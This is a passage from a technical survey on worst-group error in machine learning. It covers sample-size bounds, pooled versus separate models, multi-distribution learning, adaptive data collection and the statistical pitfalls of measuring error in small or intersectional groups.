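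When a method that discards records from larger groups ties with one that keeps them, the discarded records may have held no information about the small group, as in the lower bounds, or the method that kept them may have used them badly. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the second case using the maximum-margin classifier, which puts its boundary halfway between the closest points of two classes that it can separate perfectly. Logistic regression converges to this classifier on such data.

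In one dimension, the boundary depends only on the most extreme example from each class. If both classies follow a normal distribution, the most extreme of 100,000 examples typically lies about 4.4 standard deviations from its class's mean, and the most extreme of 200 lies about 2.7. The boundary therefore moves about 0.8 standard deviations towards the small class and misclassifies more of its members. Discarding all but 200 examples of the large class removes the shift. If the classes follow uniform distributions, which have no tails, the extremes hardly depend on sample size and undersampling makes no difference.

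The problem in this example is a rule that lets the number of examples determine where the boundary goes, not the large sample itself. A better rule could keep all the records. Other analyses also find a disadvantage in discarding records. In *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026), the main term of the error bound for undersampling depends only on the records kept. The corresponding term for oversampling, which adds artificial minority examples, is smaller because it counts all the records, though for some versions the bound is also larger if the artificial examples differ from real ones. Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024), in *Restoring balance*, calculated the exact performance of linear classifiers on data with many features and found that combining undersampling and oversampling improved performance.

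Chatterji and colleagues tested the value of majority examples more directly with CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. They began with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, used 80 per cent of them for training, and added images of one or both animals. The test set had 1,000 of each. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 points, while adding only cats raised it little or not at all and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original ratio of five to one was less than 2 points better than adding the dogs alone. The pattern was similar for four training methods designed for unbalanced data, including group DRO.

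This agrees with the theory for label shift, but it is weak evidence about demographic groups. The groups here are the two outcomes, so the correct prediction for one is always wrong for the other. Repayers in demographic groups A and C, by contrast, may have a great deal in common.

### Ruling out classifiers with the other groups' data

The worst case also assumes that H stays fully flexible on the small group after training has accounted for the other groups. Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024) objected in *To Pool or Not To Pool* that this is never true of a shared model, because it must also do well on the large groups, and their data rule out many classifiers before the small group's sample is considered. The bound for the small group then needs to cover only the classifiers that remain.

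They measure flexibility by the Rademacher average. Attach a random sign σ_j, plus or minus one with equal probability, to each of a group's m examples. The Rademacher average of a class is

R = average over signs of [ max over h of (1/m) · Σ σ_j · (loss of h on example j) ].

It is large if, for most patterns of signs, the class contains some classifier whose losses happen to match the pattern, and it is zero for a single fixed classifier. For classification error, R equals (1 − 2e)/2, where e is the average lowest error on coin tosses from the earlier method. For losses between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap of every classifier in the class is, with high probability, at most

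2R + 2ε, where ε = sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

The training objective may be the average of the groups' losses, their maximum or something in between. Constructing the smaller class for group C takes four steps.

1. Hold the samples from A and B fixed and set C's sample aside.
2. Calculate a ceiling, the lowest value of the objective that any classifier in H would reach if its sample loss on C were ε above its true loss.
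3. For each classifier, calculate a floor, the value of the objective if its sample loss on C were as far below its true loss as the uniform margin for H allows.
4. Remove every classifier whose floor is above the ceiling.

With high probability, training returns one of the remaining classifiers, which form the restricted class. Because C's sample was not used to select them, the uniform bound for C still holds when the restricted class replaces H. The true losses on C are unknown, so Cousins and colleagues use sample losses instead and widen the margins to compensate. The resulting class is larger and almost certainly contains the original restricted class.

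How many classifiers this removes depends on the objective. Suppose the lender minimises overall error, and its original classifier has a true error rate of 35 per cent on C. With δ = 0.05, ε is 8.7 points for C, and the ceiling is at most 8.26 per cent. The alternative classifier's mistakes on A and B alone amount to 9.17 per cent of all applicants, so it is excluded even if it makes no mistakes on C. The margin for C narrows because errors on the large groups already determine which classifier is chosen, which is also why C is left with a 35 per cent error rate. Under the minimax objective, the ceiling is at most 30.7 per cent if the alternative's true error rate on C is 22 per cent. That removes only classifiers that do very badly on A, B or C.

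Cousins and colleagues calculated the averages for a linear regression on artificial data with two features and three groups, trained to minimise the overall loss:

| Group size | Rademacher average of H | Rademacher average of the restricted class |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| 3,000 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.183 | 0.135 |

If the average shrinks like one over the square root of the group's size, the improvement for the smallest group is equivalent to adding about 420 members. The smallest group's average is still almost three times that of the others. The term 2ε also remains, no matter how many classifiers the other groups' data rule out. For C this term is 17.3 points at δ = 0.05, so the margin would be 17.3 points even if only one classifier were left.

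In a second experiment, with logistic regression, restricted classes gave tighter bounds under the minimax objective at every sample size. The bound for the largest group tightened most, becoming about ten times narrower. Under the overall objective, restricted classes made no difference until the samples were fairly large.

The restricted-class bound is consistent with the lower bounds. If H can label C's files independently of all others, the records from A and B rule out no labelling of C's files, so the restricted class is as flexible on C as H. If H links C's labels to those of the other groups, the bound improves whether or not the groups are alike. But the bound limits only the gap between training and true error, so a shared model may have a small gap on C and still be much worse for C than a separate classifier would be.

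### One model for everyone or one for each group

In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) define the cost of coupling as the largest difference, over all populations, between the error of the best shared classifier and that of the best set of separate classifiers, one per group. For linear rules it is at least 25 percentage points. Suppose a lender records only an applicant's group and whether the applicant owns a home, and the four combinations are equally common. In one group only homeowners repay, and in the other only non-homeowners do. A separate linear rule for each group makes no mistakes. A single linear rule has to give home ownership the same weight in both groups, even if it uses group membership as a feature, so it gets at least one of the four combinations wrong, which is 25% of applicants.

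A majority group can make this worse. If the first group is much larger than the second, the most accurate single rule that ignores group membership is right about every member of the first group and wrong about every member of the second.

Separate models avoid this, but each learns from fewer records. Dwork and colleagues' compromise trains a model for each group on everyone's data, with the other groups' records multiplied by a weight θ between 0 and 1. The right weight depends on Δ, which limits how differently two groups can rank classifiers. If one classifier beats another by some amount in one group, the difference in any other group may deviate from that amount by at most Δ. For a group with n_k members, n_o records from others and a finite class, the excess error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

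[ sqrt( 2(n_k + θ²·n_o) · ln(2|H|/δ) ) + θ·n_o·Δ ] / (n_k + θ·n_o).

The first part of the numerator reflects chance, and other groups' records reduce its effect. The second part is the bias those records introduce. With θ = 0, a class of 1,000 classifiers and δ = 0.05, the margin for C is 32.6 points. The table shows the margin with θ = 1, which pools all the records, and the number of members at which using only C's records becomes the best choice under this bound.

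| Δ | Margin for C with pooled records | Members C needs to ignore A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6.4 | 8,500 |
| 14 points | 15.4 | 1,080 |
| 30 points | 31.4 | 235 |

Below the size in the last column, some weight between 0 and 1 is better than either extreme. More records from A cannot bring the pooled margin below about Δ.

The lender's two classifiers imply that Δ is at least 14 points, since the alternative is about one point worse than the original on the other groups and 13 points better on C. Pooled training would choose the original, which is certainly 13 points worse for C than the alternative. The bound still favours pooling at 200 members, because choosing among 1,000 classifiers with so few records might produce an even worse one.

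Dwork and colleagues tested the method on more than 40 public data sets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature to define two groups of at least 100 examples each. They chose θ by cross-validation. Borrowing data from the other group improved results considerably on a number of data sets. Without borrowing, separate models did clearly worse than a shared one on several data sets. A developer may also be unable to use separate models, since some jurisdictions forbid different rules for different demographic groups in decisions such as hiring.

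Cousins and colleagues compared pooled and separate training using logistic regression with 15 features and three groups, which held 75, 20 and 5 per cent of the records. Every feature had a true coefficient of 0.3 in the largest group, 0.1 in the middle one and 0.2 in the smallest. Averaged over seven runs, pooled models almost always had a lower test loss on the two smaller groups than models trained on each group alone. For the smallest group, separate training did better only at the largest sample size, when that group had about 1,638 examples. The experiment shows that pooling can help a group with well over 200 examples. Because the researchers deliberately made the groups similar, it does not show how often real groups are similar enough for pooling to help.

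### What the groups must have in common

Pooling requires the same classifiers to be good for both groups, but the groups can have different error rates and distributions of files. A small Δ is one version of this condition, and a transfer exponent close to 1 is another. If the same file implies the same chance of repayment in both groups, the majority's records also help wherever the two groups' files overlap.

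A larger group's data can sometimes help a small group even when the two only partly agree on which rules work best. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) distinguishes weak transfer, where the best achievable rate is no better than that of the more useful sample alone, from strong transfer, where the two samples together can be much better than either. Suppose income and length of residence predict repayment equally well in group A, but in group C rules based on residence are 25 points worse than rules based on income. C's 200 records are enough to show that income rules suit C better, because a 25-point difference is larger than the sampling error in comparing two fixed rules. A's 100,000 records can't show this, but they can then determine the exact income threshold.

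Strong transfer is impossible when both the loss and the class are convex, as in linear regression. When outcomes are noisy, pooling the records can fall short of the best rate in both regimes. Fine-tuning, which trains a model on the large group and then adjusts it to the small one, is optimal in weak transfer if the groups share a best classifier. If they don't, it can do worse on the small group than training on that group's data alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that another method achieves the best rate in both regimes without information about how the groups are related. It uses each sample to exclude only the classifiers that the sample shows to be clearly worse than others. The method is mostly theoretical so far, though it runs efficiently for linear regression.

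Adding data from other hospitals has had uneven effects across patient groups and hospitals. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive-care records from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, every additional source improved accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, accuracy improved overall and for White patients, but sometimes fell significantly for Black patients and those recorded as "Other". *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) added data from three other hospitals and found that the worst group's accuracy rose from 58.3 to 83.3 per cent at one hospital and fell from 75 to 50 per cent at another. The paper attributes the fall to small samples. Changes this large may be partly chance, since 7 and 10 correct predictions out of 12 would give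 58.3 and 83.3 per cent.

For neural networks, the relevant similarity between groups may lie in how the network represents people internally. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) argues that a subgroup's share of the training data matters only in some tasks, and that these can be predicted from how separable the subgroups are in that representation. The predictions matched results on a range of data sets and models. However, the paper warns that estimates of separability from small samples are unreliable.

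Every similarity condition has the same problem, because checking it requires data from the small group. With 1,000 classifiers and 200 records, the lender knows the difference between two classifiers' errors on C only to within 32.6 points, so it cannot confirm that Δ is 5 points. An algorithm may still benefit from an unverified similarity, but the lender can include that benefit in a worst-group guarantee only by assuming the similarity or collecting more records from C.

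## Collecting more data from the groups that need it (since 2017)

Every bound so far treats the group sizes as given. For a margin of 5 percentage points with d = 10, the lender needed about 412,000 members of group C, which meant sampling about 217 million applicants from the whole population. If it could recruit applicants by group, 412,000 from each of the three groups would be enough, about 1.2 million in all. It can reduce the total further by using early results to choose which group to sample next, because it then doesn't have to plan for every group being the hardest.

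### Learning on a mixture and testing each group

In *Collaborative PAC Learning* (2017), Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues showed how much less data a learner needs when one classifier in H is perfect for every group. In one of their examples, hospitals with different patients all want to predict the same disease. Let K be the number of groups and t the highest error the developer will accept in any of them. In the simpler version of the algorithm, different groups may receive different classifiers.

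1. Draw a sample from an equal mixture of the groups and choose a classifier in H that makes no mistakes on it. The sample is large enough to keep the classifier's average error over the groups below t/4.
2. Test the classifier on fresh examples from each group, of the order of 1/t per group, and assign it to every group that passes.
3. Repeat with the groups that failed.

If the average error is at most t/4, at most half of the groups can have an error above t/2, so at least half pass each round. Fifty groups therefore need at most six rounds. Each round takes about d/t examples for training and K/t for testing, for a total on the order of (d + K)/t, ignoring logarithmic factors. Learning each group separately would take Kd/t examples.

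Hospitals that want one common classifier need more rounds. The algorithm then keeps sampling groups even after they have a good classifier, and it combines all its classifiers by majority vote. With 50 groups it trains 74 classifiers, and at least 60 per cent of them are good on each group. The vote is wrong about a person only if at least half of all the classifiers are wrong. At most 40 per cent are not good, so at least one sixth of the good ones must be wrong too. The vote's error is therefore at most six times the limit for a good classifier. The algorithm sets that limit at t/6, which keeps the vote's error to at most t.

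### Drawing the next example from the worst group

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, brought adaptive sampling to the minimax objective, without assuming that any classifier is perfect. In their first version, the developer retrains the model after every new example. The version of 2022 only adjusts it:

1. Set aside a fixed comparison set for each group and start with any model.
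2. Calculate the model's average loss on each comparison set and find the group with the highest.
3. Draw one fresh example from that group.
4. Move the model's parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on that example.
5. After T rounds of steps 2 to 4, output the average of the parameters from all rounds.

For convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, the output's highest true group loss is on average at most

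(lowest achievable) + WL/sqrt(T) + 2R.

Here W is the greatest distance the parameters can move from their starting values, L limits how steeply the loss can change, and R is the uniform margin on the comparison sets. More rounds shrink the middle term but not R, which is of the order of sqrt(D · ln(Km/δ)/m). In this expression, m is the size of the smallest comparison set and D extends the VC dimension to numerical predictions. So the smallest group still limits the guarantee, even though the algorithm can draw new members of that group whenever it chooses. If the lender used C's 200 records as the comparison set and recruited new members of C only for training, R would stay as wide as before.

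The rule can also waste nearly all its draws on a group that no model predicts well. Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing from the whole population instead with some fixed probability at each step.

The generalisation test used 101,766 hospital records, divided equally between training, comparison and testing. The model predicted readmission, and the groups were age bands. Compared with ordinary training, the rule reduced the test error of the two oldest groups, and training and test results looked similar. But the "fresh" examples came from an existing data set, so the experiment gives little evidence about what collecting new data would achieve.

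### Multi-distribution learning

*On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) studies the general problem, which later work calls multi-distribution learning. At each step, the learner chooses a group and receives a random member of it with the correct label. When it stops, it must output a model whose highest true group error is within t of the lowest that any classifier in H achieves. The aim is to do this with as few examples in total as possible.

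Their solution is again a game between a learner and a regulator, but the players collect data as they play. *Open Problem* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) gives a version for finite classes that uses two examples per round.

1. The regulator draws a group at random according to its current weights. The learner receives one example from that group, and every classifier in H that gets it wrong loses weight.
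2. The regulator receives one example from a single group and raises that group's weight if the learner's current model gets it wrong.

The output picks one round at random and uses the learner's model from that round. One example informs the learner about all the classifiers in H at once, so its need for data grows with ln|H| but not with the number of groups. The regulator needs to know only how the current model does on each group, so its need grows with K but not with H. The two costs add up instead of multiplying, and the total is of the order of

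( ln|H| + K · ln(K/δ) ) / t².

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao prove a nearly matching lower bound.

Infinite classes were harder to handle. The table shows how the bounds changed over time, with d = 1,000, K = 50 and t = 5 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Order of the bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Separate uniform convergence on each group | Kd/t² | 20 million |
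| Game on a finite approximation of H (2022) | Kd/t + (d + K)/t² | 1.4 million |
| Game with repeated retraining (2023) | d/t⁴ + K/t² | 160 million |
| Best known (2023 and 2024) | (d + K)/t² | 420,000 |

The third method, from *Open Problem*, avoids the product Kd, but with 50 groups it improves on separate learning only if t is above about 14 points. Awasthi and colleagues asked whether a sample size of (d + K)/t² was possible. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) achieved this up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of K/t. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) achieved it up to logarithmic factors.

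The saving over separate learning is a factor of Kd/(d + K), which cannot exceed K or d. This factor is about 48 in the table but only 2.3 for the lender, with three groups and d = 10. A lender with few groups gains far more from being able to recruit by group than from this saving.

These algorithms output randomised models. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also obtain a deterministic one, but its highest error may be up to twice the minimax error plus t. The guarantee only bounds how far the model is from the best one, so the developer has to test it on fresh examples from every group to learn its actual highest error. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 1,520 examples per group for 50 groups and a margin of 5 percentage points.

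### Where the saving comes from

Uniform convergence bounds the error of every classifier in H on every group, but the developer uses only one model. For the lender's group C, the margin was 145 points for any model from the class and 10.9 for one classifier fixed in advance. Multi-distribution learning needs the extra data for choosing from all of H only once, to learn on mixtures of groups. It then needs only enough data from each group to check the models it produces.

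Blum and colleagues give an example in which uniform convergence takes much more data than learning does. Each group consists of one common type of applicant and d rare types of its own, which together make up a share 2t of the group. Nobody repays, and H contains every rule that predicts repayment for at most d rare types in total. If the sample misses more than half of some group's rare types, the rule that predicts repayment for exactly the missing types fits the sample perfectly, yet its error on the group is above t. To exclude such rules in advance, the developer needs about d/(4t) examples from every group. With d = 1,000, K = 50, t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the total is at least 237,500. But because each rule is wrong on at most d rare types, its error can exceed t on only one group. The algorithm can identify that group with a small test on each group, then collect more data there.

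A developer whose data set is already complete cannot react in this way. According to Awasthi and colleagues, minimax learning from data collected in advance requires on the order of Kd/t² examples. The lower total for multi-distribution learning is consistent with this, and with the earlier lower bound for a group C that has d types of file of its own that H shatters. In that case an adaptive learner also needs about d/t² examples from C, but it doesn't have to draw as many from every other group. H has VC dimension d over all the groups together, so if C contains d such types, the other groups can contain none. A developer who fixes the group sizes beforehand doesn't know which group is the hard one, and so has to collect enough examples from each of the K groups in case it is.

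If only 200 examples from C are available, the old limit applies in full. The formula also contains a K/t² term, so every group needs on the order of 1/t² examples, however easy it turns out to be.

### How often the learner must look at the results

Real data collection happens in waves, because recruiting people and waiting for their outcomes take time. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of ln(K)/t² rounds, which is about 1,600 for K = 50 groups and t = 5 percentage points. A lender that has to wait a year in each round to see who repays could not complete even ten.

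Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, studied what a learner can do in fewer rounds. If one classifier is perfect for every group, a learner with r rounds needs about d · K^(c/r)/t examples, where c stays between two constants. With c = 1 and 50 groups, it would need about 50 times d/t examples in one round, 7 times in two rounds and 3.7 times in three, so most of the reduction comes in the first few rounds. Without a perfect classifier, their method needs about (d + K)/t² examples and roughly sqrt(K) rounds, or about seven rounds for 50 groups if we ignore logarithms. The paper also proves that the number of rounds must grow like some power of K within its optimisation framework, though a method outside that framework might need fewer.

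### Noisy outcomes and fast rates

With a perfect classifier, the cost grows like 1/t, and without any assumption it grows like 1/t². Between these extremes, one classifier may be the best for every group while each person's outcome still differs from its prediction with some limited probability, say 25 per cent. For a single group, about d/t examples are then enough, so the fast rate survives the noise. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that it does not survive for many groups. Every algorithm needs at least of the order of

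d/t + K · min( 1/t², d/t )

examples, even if it may give each group its own classifier.

The second term is the number of examples needed for checking. Suppose the best possible error is 25 per cent and the developer wants to know whether a classifier's error on group C is 25 per cent or t higher. Counting its mistakes takes about 1/t² examples, because the noise affects the count. The developer could instead find C's best classifier from about d/t examples and compare the two. This comparison needs only about 1/t more examples, because people on whom the two classifiers agree cancel out, but the developer has by then learned a separate classifier for C. Since the original classifier may fall short on any of the K groups, the developer has to run one of these checks on every group.

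For d = 1,000 and K = 50, the formulas give these numbers of examples, again without constants and logarithms:

| Excess error t | No noise | 25% noise | 25% noise, groups learned separately | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 21,000 | 40,000 | 1 million | 420,000 |
| 1 point | 105,000 | 600,000 | 5 million | 10.5 million |
| 0.1 points | 1.05 million | 51 million | 50 million | 1.05 billion |

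At 5 points, the noise roughly doubles the number of examples needed, but sharing data between groups still reduces that number greatly. At 0.1 points, sharing doesn't reduce it at all. The fast rates that Sun and colleagues proved for multi-group learning are consistent with this, because their guarantee requires enough examples from each group to choose among all the classifiers in H.

Hanashiro and colleagues also give an algorithm for the minimax benchmark that uses about K(t + η)/t² examples for checking, where η is the minimax error. Checking therefore needs few examples when the best model makes almost no mistakes in any group. If the model must instead come close to each group's own lowest error, which the developer does not know, the lower bound rises by K · sqrt(d)/t.

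### Splitting a fixed budget

Most developers cannot run an adaptive algorithm but do decide how many people to recruit from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling law for this decision. The loss on group i is approximately

a_i · n_i^(−r) + b_i · n^(−s) + c_i.

The first term depends on the group's own examples, the second on the whole sample, and c_i is the loss that no amount of data removes. With separate models for each group, b_i is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, a_i is zero.

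Suppose the developer wants the lowest overall loss from a fixed total n. The last two terms are then constant, and the best allocation makes one more example equally valuable in every group. This happens when n_i is proportional to

(p_i · a_i)^(1/(r + 1)),

where p_i is the group mass. If the groups differ only in mass, this gives the smallest groups more than their share of the population. For the lender's 105,200 records and r = 1/2, the best allocation is about 91,350 from A, 12,400 from B and 1,450 from C. C would receive seven times its present number, even though the aim is only to reduce the overall loss. Under the minimax objective with the same assumptions, each group would receive a third.

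Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five data sets with two groups each, letting the exponents differ by group.

| Data and prediction | Group | Exponent r, own group | Exponent s, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, moves by air or land | animals | 0.47 | no effect |
| | vehicles | 0.54 | no effect |
| Skin lesions, malignant or benign | aged 55 and over | 0.20 | no effect |
| | under 55 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
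| Book reviews, rating | history | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| | fantasy | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Online courses, certificate earned | secondary education or less | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| | more than secondary | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Census, income above $50,000 | women | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| | men | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Halving the term takes four times as much data when the exponent is 0.5, and 32 times as much when it is 0.2. For the photographs, only the group's own examples reduce its error, and they do so at about the theoretical rate. For the reviews, courses and census, the total number of examples matters more, so recruiting from one group would help that group less. The estimates are unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading them as prescriptions.

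The law also assumes that additional data never hurt, which was false for the skin lesions. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving out that study's images raised the chance that the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

A second experiment varied each group's share of the training data while keeping the total size fixed. Over a wide middle range of shares, overall loss hardly changed, but the group losses changed considerably. A developer can therefore often reduce the worst group's loss with little increase in average loss. Group DRO and reweighting helped most when one group made up very little of the training data, and their advantage shrank once the shares were well chosen.

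Finally, they simulated a developer who uses a pilot sample to plan the main one. From 2,500 reviews of each genre, they estimated the law and chose the split with the lowest predicted worst-group loss. Over ten trials, this split gave a lower worst-group loss on average than equal shares or population shares, and the overall loss was no higher. But the recommended split varied greatly between pilots, so a pilot is a poor guide to a main sample many times its size. For a new sample of 5,000, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02 to 4 per cent, and for 40,000 from 0.002 to 82 per cent.

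### Rare and reluctant groups

Choosing group sizes is easy only if the developer can find members of each group. If the lender learns someone's group only after paying for the record, it must buy an average of 526 records to find each member of C. A branch where one client in ten belongs to C would be a cheaper source even if each record cost fifty times as much.

Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, work out how to divide a budget between such sources. They maximise the effective sample size, which equals

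1 / Σ ( q_g² / n_g ),

where q_g is the importance of group g and n_g is its expected number of examples. In their example, a researcher has $1,000 to estimate average body mass index in a state where 25 per cent of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per person, and 80 per cent of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and its patients match the state. Spending everything at the urban clinic gives 1,000 people but an effective size of 346, and the rural clinic alone gives 500. The best plan takes 152 people from the urban clinic and 424 from the rural one, for an effective size of 529.

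Harding and colleagues prove that this plan is optimal for estimating averages. They also prove that the same quantity controls the excess error in classification, though their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that grows with the number of groups. This error is an average over groups, not the highest group error. By the same formula, the lender's 105,200 records have an effective size of only 1,727 if it gives its three groups equal importance. The method assumes that members of a group are alike wherever the developer finds them, but members of C who use a particular branch may differ from the rest of the group.

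A lender may have many applicants' files but can learn whether an applicant repays only by granting the loan. If everyone above an unknown income repays and no one below it does, a lender with 1,000 files can find that income with about ten outcomes, by checking the middle file and halving the range each time. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) studies how far such reductions in the number of outcomes needed extend to several groups. Even for one group, the best bounds contain the term ν²/t², where ν is the lowest error in H, so noisy outcomes remove most of the advantage when t is small.

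Awasthi, Kale and Pensia (2024), in *Semi-supervised Group DRO*, consider small groups with hardly any known outcomes. They assume that the best model for some large group also does well on the small one. Their algorithm uses the large group's model to fill in the small group's missing outcomes, then trains a minimax model on all the data. In one example with 20 features, two large groups follow the same linear rule with opposite signs, and the small group follows one of the two. One known outcome from the small group was enough to identify which rule it followed, while ordinary minimax training needed about 20.

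Some groups have good reasons not to take part. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can burden a group with surveillance or bypass its consent. To test one fixed classifier on C to within 5 points at δ = 0.05, the lender needs 738 members. It would have to screen about 388,000 people from the general population to find them, or twice as many if half of C's members refuse. If those who refuse differ from those who agree, the estimate will be wrong however many people the lender recruits. Some groups are also too small for this test. For example, the CFPB counted 631 home purchase loans for Samoan borrowers across the whole United States in 2020, which would not be enough.

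## Measuring the error of small groups (2022 to 2026)

A small group makes a model hard to test as well as to train, because testing requires people whose records were not used in training, and a small group has few to spare.

### Estimates from held-out data

Suppose the lender has a second set of 105,200 records, with the same group sizes, and uses it only to test the finished classifier. The test data had no influence on the choice of classifier, so the VC dimension drops out of the margin. For K groups, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give group i a margin of

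sqrt( ln(2K/δ) / (2n_i) ).

With K = 3 and δ = 0.05, the margins for one fixed classifier are about 0.005 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.11 for C, compared with a training margin of 1.45 for C. More test records from A or B would not narrow C's margin.

Testing 30 groups instead of 3 widens the margin for 200 people only from 10.9 to 13.3 points. A shortage of people can widen it more. If the lender has only 200 members of C and holds out half of them for testing, the margin is 15.5 points, and 100 members are left for training. The lender also has to account for every model it tests. If it compares 20 models on the test set and keeps the best, 20K replaces K, and C's margin with 200 test records is 13.9 points.

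Auditors usually replace Hoeffding's margin with a narrower approximation such as the Wilson interval, which contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. If the classifier is wrong about 70 of C's 200 members, the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 28.7 to 41.8 per cent. The interval is also sensible when the classifier makes no mistakes on a group. For a group of ten, it then runs from 0 to 28 per cent, whereas the usual polling formula gives a margin of zero.

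### The worst of many noisy groups

Choosing a classifier by its training errors tends to make the highest group error look too low. A test set removes that bias, but the highest group error measured on it tends to be too high, because taking the maximum favours groups whose error was overestimated by chance.

Suppose an auditor tests a classifier on 30 groups of 50 people, and its true error is exactly 10 per cent in every group. The expected number of mistakes is five per group, but the actual number varies by chance. On average, the worst of the 30 groups has 9.7 mistakes, a measured error of 19 per cent. In more than half of such audits, at least one group has a measured error of 20 per cent or more. The best group averages about 2.5 per cent, so the auditor would typically report a gap of 17 points between groups with the same true error. With 500 people per group, the worst group's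 measured error would be about 13 per cent.

Someone who retested the worst-looking group on 50 new people should expect an error of 10 per cent. The bias therefore does most harm when an auditor uses the same data to find the worst group and to estimate its error.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the same bias affects every common summary of group differences they found in research papers and software, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Noise spreads the observed rates further apart than the true ones. For the variance across groups, the size of the bias is exact:

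expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In the example, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 / 50 = 0.0018, so the observed errors would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points.

Subtracting the sampling variance removes the bias. The bootstrap, a popular way to put an interval around such a summary, increases the bias because it draws new samples from the observed one, which adds the sampling noise a second time. In the example, the group errors in a bootstrap sample would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the sampling variance twice. On American census data, the differences between groups were significant under the usual methods but not under the corrected one. Their correction applies to the variance, so an auditor who wants to know the highest group error needs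 a different method.

### How small intersections get

Combining a few attributes can produce tiny groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of its 2,689 women, 620 are over 80, and 6 of those are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age band and ethnicity, 8 have fewer than ten patients and nearly half have fewer than 25.

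Some error rates count only people with a particular outcome, which shrinks the sample further. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, October 2026) audited a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, using hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. The test set has 4,400 stays, of which 494 ended in death. Five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance divide it into 30 groups of 9 to 817 patients. The median group has about 46 patients but only five deaths, and its sensitivity, the share of deaths that the model predicted, is calculated from those five alone.

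The model predicted 17 of 18 deaths among Black women with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, but only 2 of 5 among Black women whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid. Al Noman and colleagues use this contrast to show that the sensitivity for all Black patients, 80.5 per cent, can hide large differences, though they warn that the figure based on five deaths is imprecise. Its Wilson interval is 12 to 77 per cent, compared with 74 to 99 per cent for the Medicare group. If the two true sensitivities were equal, a split at least this uneven in this direction would occur about 2 per cent of the time. But the paper's table contains 17 groups, and therefore 136 pairs, so it would not be surprising to find one such pair by chance.

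The audit measures false positive rates more precisely than sensitivities, because most patients survive. The false positive rate was 15.3 per cent for white women without Medicare or Medicaid and 23.0 per cent for white men with Medicare. Each group has more than 500 survivors, and the difference is 3.4 standard errors. Their sensitivities were 68.3 and 78.2 per cent, but these are based on 41 and 101 deaths and differ by only 1.2 standard errors, so the groups are too small to compare on sensitivity.

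Al Noman and colleagues tabulate only the groups with at least five deaths. This leaves out 13 of the 30 groups, with 343 patients and 26 deaths between them. Even five deaths are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. If the true sensitivity is 80 per cent, the model has a one in three chance of predicting all five.

### More groups from the same test set

Every additional group leaves fewer test examples for the others. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (November 2026), Marchenko and Somov measured the effect of this in an unusual setting, prompt optimisation. A prompt is the written instruction that a language model receives with its task, and prompt optimisation is an automatic search for a wording that leads to fewer mistakes. Researchers often judge the result by how much accuracy improves in the worst group.

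Marchenko and Somov compared 22 optimised prompts with the original prompt on 4,991 examples from MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues had also used. On the whole test set, 17 of the 22 were significantly better. They then divided the same examples at random into more and more groups and compared the prompts by their worst-group accuracy. The average gain did not change, but the confidence intervals widened roughly with the square root of the number of groups. With ten groups, none of the 22 gains was significant. Since the groups were random and had no real differences between them, the gains lost significance simply because each group had about 500 examples.

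An apparent gain can also be due to luck. In this study, CivilComments has eight groups, based on the identity a comment mentions. The best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points, but Marchenko and Somov estimated that the best of 36 would show a gain of 2.7 points on average even if none were better than the original. Across their three data sets, this chance gain was about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test set.

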